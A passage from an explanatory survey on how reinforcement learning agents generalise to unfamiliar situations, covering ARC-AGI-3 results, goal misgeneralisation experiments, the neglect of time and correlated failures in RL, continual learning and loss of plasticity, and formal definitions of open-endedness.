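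To guard against this, the foundation made the hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. Memorising the public games is therefore not enough, but a model could still have practised the general routine of pressing each key, seeing what moves, guessing the goal and planning a route. The foundation's analysis of Astra doesn't describe what the model trained on, so how much of the improvement comes from such practice is unknown. Better general reasoning probably accounts for some of it too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which practice on puzzle games would not explain.

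Even if practice explains much of the rise, Astra still discovered new rules efficiently. In that case, its achievement would be the same as AdA's in XLand, where the rules were new but their general form was familiar. Testing the same model on unfamiliar games in an unfamiliar format would be one way to separate the two explanations. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, that is a single run of a sequel, and the model may have read a great deal about the original.

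ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out parts of the problem that Lehman and colleagues describe. The player knows from the start that the game is unfamiliar, so it never has to detect a change. Mistakes use up moves but do no lasting harm, so an agent can safely learn by trying things, which would be dangerous with unknown mushrooms. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed, predictable mechanics and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra's score proves general intelligence.

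### The experiments side by side

The experiments differ in what they held constant and in how much the agent could adapt. Nobody outside the companies can say what stayed constant for the ARC-AGI-3 models, because the models' training data are so broad.

| Experiment | Constant in training | Change at test | Adaptation allowed | Result | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved coin (Langosco and colleagues; figures from Armstrong and colleagues) | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | None | Coin reached in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for always moving right | The levels rewarded running right just as much as seeking the coin |
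| Coin in the last fifth of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization*) | Coin never in the first four fifths | Coin anywhere | Memory within an episode | Agents collected coins anywhere | Coin position had varied, so only its range was new |
| Misleading partner (*Goal Misgeneralization*) | Partner always right | Partner takes the worst route | Memory, with rewards visible | Far worse than random movement | Training never rewarded doubting a partner |
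| Easier Atari games (Blüml and colleagues) | One version of each game | Simplified version | None for agents, practice for people | IMPALA lost over half its score in 10 of 15 games; people improved in 13 | Researchers selected variations on which agents did worse |
| Altered payoffs (Kejriwal and colleagues) | One set of payoffs, with no training | 20 other sets | Reacting to the opponent only | Significant shifts for 28 of 30 strategies | Hand-written strategies; shifts include gains |
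| ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | Unknown | New rules and goals in each game | Learning across the levels of a game | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Practice on similar games |

The agents that failed most clearly had narrow training and little or no means of adapting. The most successful system had both broad training and a long memory. The same trained model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, so memory clearly made a difference. No experiment in the table compares very broad training with narrower training while holding memory fixed.

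### Driving in another country

Lehman and colleagues' example of a change that would defeat current methods is moving a self-driving car from America to Britain. They wrote in January 2025 that doing this with a policy trained only on American data, without further training, "currently seems exceedingly ambitious". People regularly make the same switch, if uncomfortably. The remark is a judgement about difficulty, not the result of a trial.

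The example has the same structure as the moved coin. In data from ordinary American roads, "keep to the right" and "keep to the side that local law requires" nearly always lead to the same steering, so a policy could learn either. It could also learn "do what the other cars do", which would work in British traffic but fail on an empty road. The policy would score nearly the same on American tests whichever of the three rules it learned.

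Developers know about driving on the left, though, so it is hardly an unknown unknown. They could prepare a car for it, for instance by mirroring the training footage and steering commands while keeping the lettering on signs readable. The comparison with human drivers is also uneven, because a visitor to Britain already knows which side to drive on and can read the rules before setting off. A fair test would give the car the same information, which the zero-shot rule permits as long as the car gets no training on British roads.

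Lehman and colleagues' smaller examples are closer to the situations that worry them. A car might obey traffic lights being carried on a trailer, or treat a plastic bag blowing across the road as an obstacle. Such cases can arise in the car's home city. A developer can add each one to the training data after it happens, but by then a car has already met it on the road.

A report from Waymo, Wayve or another developer that its car drives well in a new country would be evidence of zero-shot generalisation only if no driving data from that country went into training. If the developer first spent months collecting local data, the report would show how quickly the system adapts, which is commercially important but is a different ability. Readers would also need to know how much local data the developer used, including any detailed maps made beforehand, how often human safety drivers had to take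 over compared with at home, and who chose the routes and counted the interventions. A company that does both can avoid the roads where its car is most likely to fail.

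## Does it matter that new situations arise over time?

Moving a car from America to Britain is a single change on a known day, but a car that stays in service for ten years will meet many changes, some of which nobody foresaw when it was built. Lehman and colleagues criticise zero-shot generalisation for leaving out this gradual arrival of new situations. The opposing view is that a fixed policy with a memory, retrained from time to time, can handle a changing world well enough.

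### A test with no calendar

The contextual MDP doesn't let contexts change over time. The context stays the same throughout an episode, and the testing contexts form a fixed set with fixed probabilities. The test score is an average over that set, so a tester can run the levels in any order and expect the same result. Nothing an agent does on one level makes the next one harder, so an agent that crashes on level 7 starts level 8 undamaged.

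The formalism allows change within an episode if the designer includes the changing quantity in the state, such as the ground friction under a delivery robot. However, it cannot represent a world that changes over time between episodes.

### The four charges

Lehman and colleagues trace the neglect of time in reinforcement learning to four habits, one of which is assuming a static world. Most formulations don't distinguish the training environment from the one where the agent will work, and they assume that neither will change. Zero-shot generalisation does separate the training contexts from the testing contexts, but the testing contexts still stay the same.

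The next charge concerns the *discount factor*, the number γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards smaller weights. The agent maximises the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A disaster that loses the agent 1,000 points at that distance therefore counts as a loss of 0.04 points now, and the agent would accept it for an immediate gain of 0.05. Designers can move γ closer to 1, but this makes learning slower and noisier. They can also train the agent to maximise its average reward per step, which needs no discount. Lehman and colleagues object that the theory behind this option often assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake.

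They also object that reinforcement learning treats episodes as independent. A robot might finish a task slightly sooner by straining its motors. Training rewards this because the wear is negligible within one episode and the next starts with fresh motors. A real robot's motors stay worn, and it starts each task wherever the last one ended.

The remaining criticism is that training data carry no dates. Many algorithms learn from batches that mix old and recent experience without marking which mistakes the agent made early in training. A person can remember an old mistake and how they learned to avoid it, and can draw a general lesson from both. A rare disaster can also get lost among thousands of ordinary experiences, whereas a child can learn from touching a hot stove once. Researchers have given agents explicit memories of past episodes, but Lehman and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that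 these were not yet common in practice.

The standard zero-shot test uses a static world and sealed episodes. Discounting and undated data affect how an agent learns, and any harm they do is unlikely to show up in a test made of short episodes. The objection to undated data is also weaker for agents with long memories. A language model that takes notes during a long game has an ordered record of its own mistakes, even if its training data had no order.

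### When every copy fails at once

Copies of one policy can fail together, and this matters even if the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 identical cars, and that each crashes on one day in 1,000 on average. If the crashes are independent, there will be about one a day, and a day with ten or more will come about once in 25,000 years. Suppose instead that the only cause is a rare kind of weather that makes every car crash. The company will then have, on average, 999 days without a crash for every day with 1,000. A city's ambulances could cope with the first case but not the second. The average return per car is the same in both, so an objective based on that average doesn't distinguish between them.

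Lehman and colleagues make the same point about language models, where a trick that makes one copy break its rules may work on every copy. Running several different policies would limit how many fail together, but it would also multiply the auditing work, which is one reason Kirk and colleagues give for preferring a single fixed policy.

The risk of failure can also accumulate over the life of one agent. Lehman and colleagues compare this to Russian roulette, where each round looks acceptable on its own. An agent that must complete 100 steps in a row, each 99% reliable, completes them all only 37% of the time.

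### An illustration of survival

The agent that scores higher on a static test can be the wrong choice for long use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent A scores 0.95 on the test and agent B scores 0.90. In each period of use, A has a 2% chance of meeting something that permanently ends its operation, and B has a 0.2% chance. If an agent's chance of such an event is h per period, it survives n periods with probability (1 − h)^n.

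| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the static test | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance per period of an event that ends its operation | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of surviving 100 periods | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Expected total score over 100 periods | 41 | 82 |

The last row assumes that an agent earns its test score in every period it begins. B earns about twice as much as A because it is usually still running.

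Adding the fatal events to the test would not correct the ranking. If they appeared at their true frequency and each scored zero, A would average 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93 and B would average 0.90 × 0.998 = 0.90. The test resets the agent after each failure, so a fatal event loses the score for only one episode. In use, the agent also loses the score for every later period.

The static test gives the right answer for short use, because A's expected total stays ahead of B's for seven periods and falls behind only in the eighth. It would also give the right answer for long use if someone could replace a failed agent immediately and at little cost.

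The example assumes that the higher-scoring agent is more fragile. Whether this is common among real agents is an empirical question, and skill could just as well lower the chance of disaster. The example also gives the fatal events definite probabilities, so it is about risk in Knight's sense. A designer who knew those probabilities could train on very long episodes that end when the agent breaks down, and ordinary reinforcement learning would then favour B.

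### The case for a fixed policy

Supporters of the standard approach can start by treating change as a hidden part of the state. Worn motors, a new season or altered traffic rules are then variables that the agent can't see directly but can infer from what happens. Kumar and colleagues trained a walking robot that worked this way, updating its estimate of its surroundings as they changed.

This works for changes the designer has simulated, so it doesn't answer Lehman and colleagues' objection to incomplete lists. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, adopt a more general model from earlier work, the *history process*, which needs no such list. The probabilities of the next observation depend on the agent's action and on everything that has happened so far, and the agent can't reset the world or return to an earlier history. This model can describe almost any change, but it assumes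 so little that it doesn't help a designer choose what to simulate.

Developers can also keep up by retraining: they deploy a fixed policy, collect records of its failures, and release an improved version every few months. Kirk and colleagues see zero-shot and continual learning as mostly complementary. They suggest that methods for coping with unfamiliar domains may also suit continual learning if researchers treat the domain as shifting over time.

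Behdin and colleagues accept that a fixed policy is sometimes enough. One checkers program plays perfectly, so further learning can't improve its results. They also list famous agents that stopped learning before they were deployed, including AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion experiments. They think these agents succeeded because the environment was stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was short or limited in scope.

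They argue that an agent should otherwise keep learning after deployment whenever it still receives a reward signal. The world may change because of the agent's own actions, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes, or for outside reasons. People may also revise the agent's goals, and entirely new situations may appear.

Behdin and colleagues support this with two commercial cases. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers use programmers' reactions as a reward and complete a cycle of deployment and data collection in one and a half to two hours. The system made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, introduced an algorithm in 2021 that keeps learning which driver to send to which passenger, and reported more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

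Both companies get quick feedback and can tolerate mistakes, since a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. An agent that eats unknown mushrooms has neither advantage. The reported gains also come from systems that keep improving at a task they already perform, so these gains don't show that a learning agent would survive a new kind of event.

Cursor's method is also close to periodic retraining with a very short interval. The practical disagreement is therefore partly about how often to update a policy and whether to use rewards from deployment. If one copy of an agent makes a fatal mistake, retraining can teach the other copies to avoid it, provided they haven't all made it already.

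### What continual reinforcement learning has found

Behdin and colleagues take their definition of continual reinforcement learning from Abel and colleagues, who call a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. The definition describes the problem rather than the method, so a problem can be continual even if every existing algorithm handles it badly.

Existing algorithms suffer from *catastrophic forgetting*, where learning something new damages an older skill, and *loss of plasticity*, where a long history of learning makes a network worse at learning anything else. In the preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks gradually lost their ability to learn new tasks, sometimes severely.

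Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds one step to ordinary training: the algorithm continually selects a small part of the network and resets it to new starting values. This prevented the loss in their image experiments and in one preliminary reinforcement learning experiment.

Loss of plasticity complicates the case for periodic retraining, because each further update to the same network may achieve less. Training a new network from scratch avoids the problem but takes more computation each time. The evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* cites work in which early experience harmed an agent's later learning, and suggests that loss of plasticity may be the cause.

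Some researchers argue that an agent would need to keep learning even if its environment never changed. Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) holds that in many problems the agent is far smaller than its environment. For example, a courier robot in an unchanging city might have enough memory to store the streets of only one district. Its best policy would be to learn each district when it gets there and forget the previous one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) also argues that limits on data and computation can make constant adaptation worthwhile in a stationary environment.

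*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) tries to give the hypothesis a firmer basis. Earlier work set an explicit limit on the agent's capacity, so the results depend on the limit the researcher chose. The 2025 paper instead models the agent as a computation running inside the environment. The environment always has more capacity than the agent because it contains the agent and everything else.

Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues (2024), who argue that networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If they are right, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator should transfer to the real world without further learning. If the world is too big to compress into such a representation, agents will always have to choose what to remember and forget.

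Neither hypothesis settles whether new situations matter in practice, because a task may involve only a small part of the world. A lift controller, for example, is far smaller than the city around it and still works well for years.

### Tests that still reset the world

Much of the evidence on continual learning comes from tests that keep the conveniences Lehman and colleagues criticise. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list three in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. Researchers often divide experience into separate tasks and tell the agent when a new one begins. They return the agent to a starting position after each attempt. They also choose an algorithm's settings by running it through a whole lifetime and keeping those that worked best, which gives the agent information from its own future.

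A hidden reset can also make the world look inconsistent. If an agent uses up all the food in an area and the tester silently restores it, the agent may learn that food returns by itself. Meinert and colleagues therefore want agents to learn in one uninterrupted lifetime, with no signals that separate one task from the next.

This is one of ten properties they recommend for a continual learner. Others include keeping old skills while remaining able to learn new ones, working within fixed limits on memory and computation, and remembering events whose consequences appear much later. They know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in one agent. They call the list opinionated and don't claim that an agent must have every property, so the absence of such an agent doesn't prove the field has failed.

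Each current benchmark covers part of the problem. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one built on the game Doom that changes the lighting, textures and objects in a maze, and another that gives a robot arm a series of manipulation tasks. The survey concludes that no single benchmark is ideal. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) tests forgetting, adaptation and memory use in video-game navigation. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) introduces damage to two simulated walking robots and adds safety limits to the robot-arm tasks.

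The damaged robots come closest to the situations that worry Lehman and colleagues, because a broken leg changes the effect of every action. However, the researchers chose the damage and built it into the simulator. These benchmarks test whether an agent can keep up with a changing world, but not whether it would cope with a change that nobody had planned.

### Novelty and learnability

A world that keeps producing new things is different from one that merely varies. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition of the difference. A *system* produces a series of *artefacts*, which can be anything from scientific papers to game-playing policies. An *observer* studies the artefacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artefact T after seeing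 the first t. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any fixed t, there is always a later artefact that is harder to predict. For every T > t there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the series makes any given later artefact easier to predict. If t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A simple case that meets both conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t, which gives these errors:

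| Artefacts seen | Error on artefact 4 | Error on artefact 5 | Error on artefact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability.

Hughes and colleagues use two examples of a television that is not open-ended to show why both conditions are necessary. A screen of random static is learnable, but the observer soon learns how the static behaves, and after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each switch may be a surprise, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

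By the same reasoning, a standard zero-shot test isn't open-ended either. Procgen levels are independent draws from one generator, so an observer who has studied t levels expects the same error on level t + 1 as on level t + 1,000. Individual levels may be surprising, but later ones are no more surprising on average.

The definition also gives a reason to keep learning. In an open-ended world, an observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something later that is harder to predict, and would have predicted it better by continuing to learn. Hughes and colleagues link this to Knightian uncertainty, saying somewhat loosely that an open-ended system produces such uncertainty in an observer who is learning.

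However, the definition measures prediction errors, which may not reduce an agent's reward. A delivery robot can do its job without being able to predict next year's fashions. The observer may also learn through memory alone, so the argument doesn't show that an agent has to change its network's parameters. The definition also doesn't cover a shock unconnected to anything before it, because it fails the learnability condition.

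The definition of open-endedness depends on the observer and on how long they watch. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, the agent from the second XLand project, as open-ended for about a month of training. After that, its new abilities began to level off because its tasks were not rich enough and its network was too small. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can solve every obstacle course its generator can describe. Both are therefore more limited than the world Lehman and colleagues have in mind.

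### Tests with a calendar

Lehman and colleagues suggest several experiments that would bring time or unforeseen change into machine learning. One would train language models on text in the order people wrote it. Competing models could diversify as the dates advance, and researchers would discard those that cope badly with each new period. The proposal, from January 2025, included no results. A much simpler version trains a model on data up to a certain date and tests it on something that appeared later. OpenAI's single run of GPT-5.6 Sol on *Slay the Spire 2* was an informal test of this kind.

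Another proposal is to have a language model generate rare but realistic changes and edit a simulator's code to include them. Lehman and colleagues noted that researchers had begun to do this, mainly to extend what agents can do rather than to test how they handle unforeseen situations. The changes would be more informative as a hidden test than as training material, with results reported separately for new values of existing factors of variation and for new factors.

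The remaining proposal is to apply diversify-and-filter to a varied population of trained policies. The closest test that Lehman and colleagues cite comes from artificial life, where simulated populations adapted to sudden changes.

This test needs a comparison that separates robust policies from lucky ones. Researchers could expose 100 policies to ten changes, keep the ten best, and test them alongside ten randomly chosen policies on ten further changes of different kinds. If the best ten did no better than the random ten on the later changes, the selection would have favoured luck, or skills specific to the earlier changes.

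Meinert and colleagues propose testing an agent over a single lifetime. They have designed a small, playable world in which the consequences of an agent's actions persist, and outlined how to use it as a benchmark. The benchmark would score particular abilities separately instead of giving one total score. The world's simple rules should make failures easier to diagnose, but a small world with fixed rules will eventually stop producing new situations.

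A direct test of this dispute would put three agents through the same long series of changes, with no resets. One would have fixed parameters and a memory, another would also receive scheduled retraining, and the third would learn continually. People outside the development team would choose the changes after the initial training. The researchers would score the agents on an ordinary static test beforehand, then record each agent's reward during the series and when it broke down.

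If the static scores predicted which agents lasted longest, it would matter little in practice that the static tests leave out time. If the scores did not predict this, and the retrained or constantly learning agents outlasted the fixed one, the result would support the objection about time. It would support diversify-and-filter only if a varied population also outlasted the same number of copies of the best single agent.
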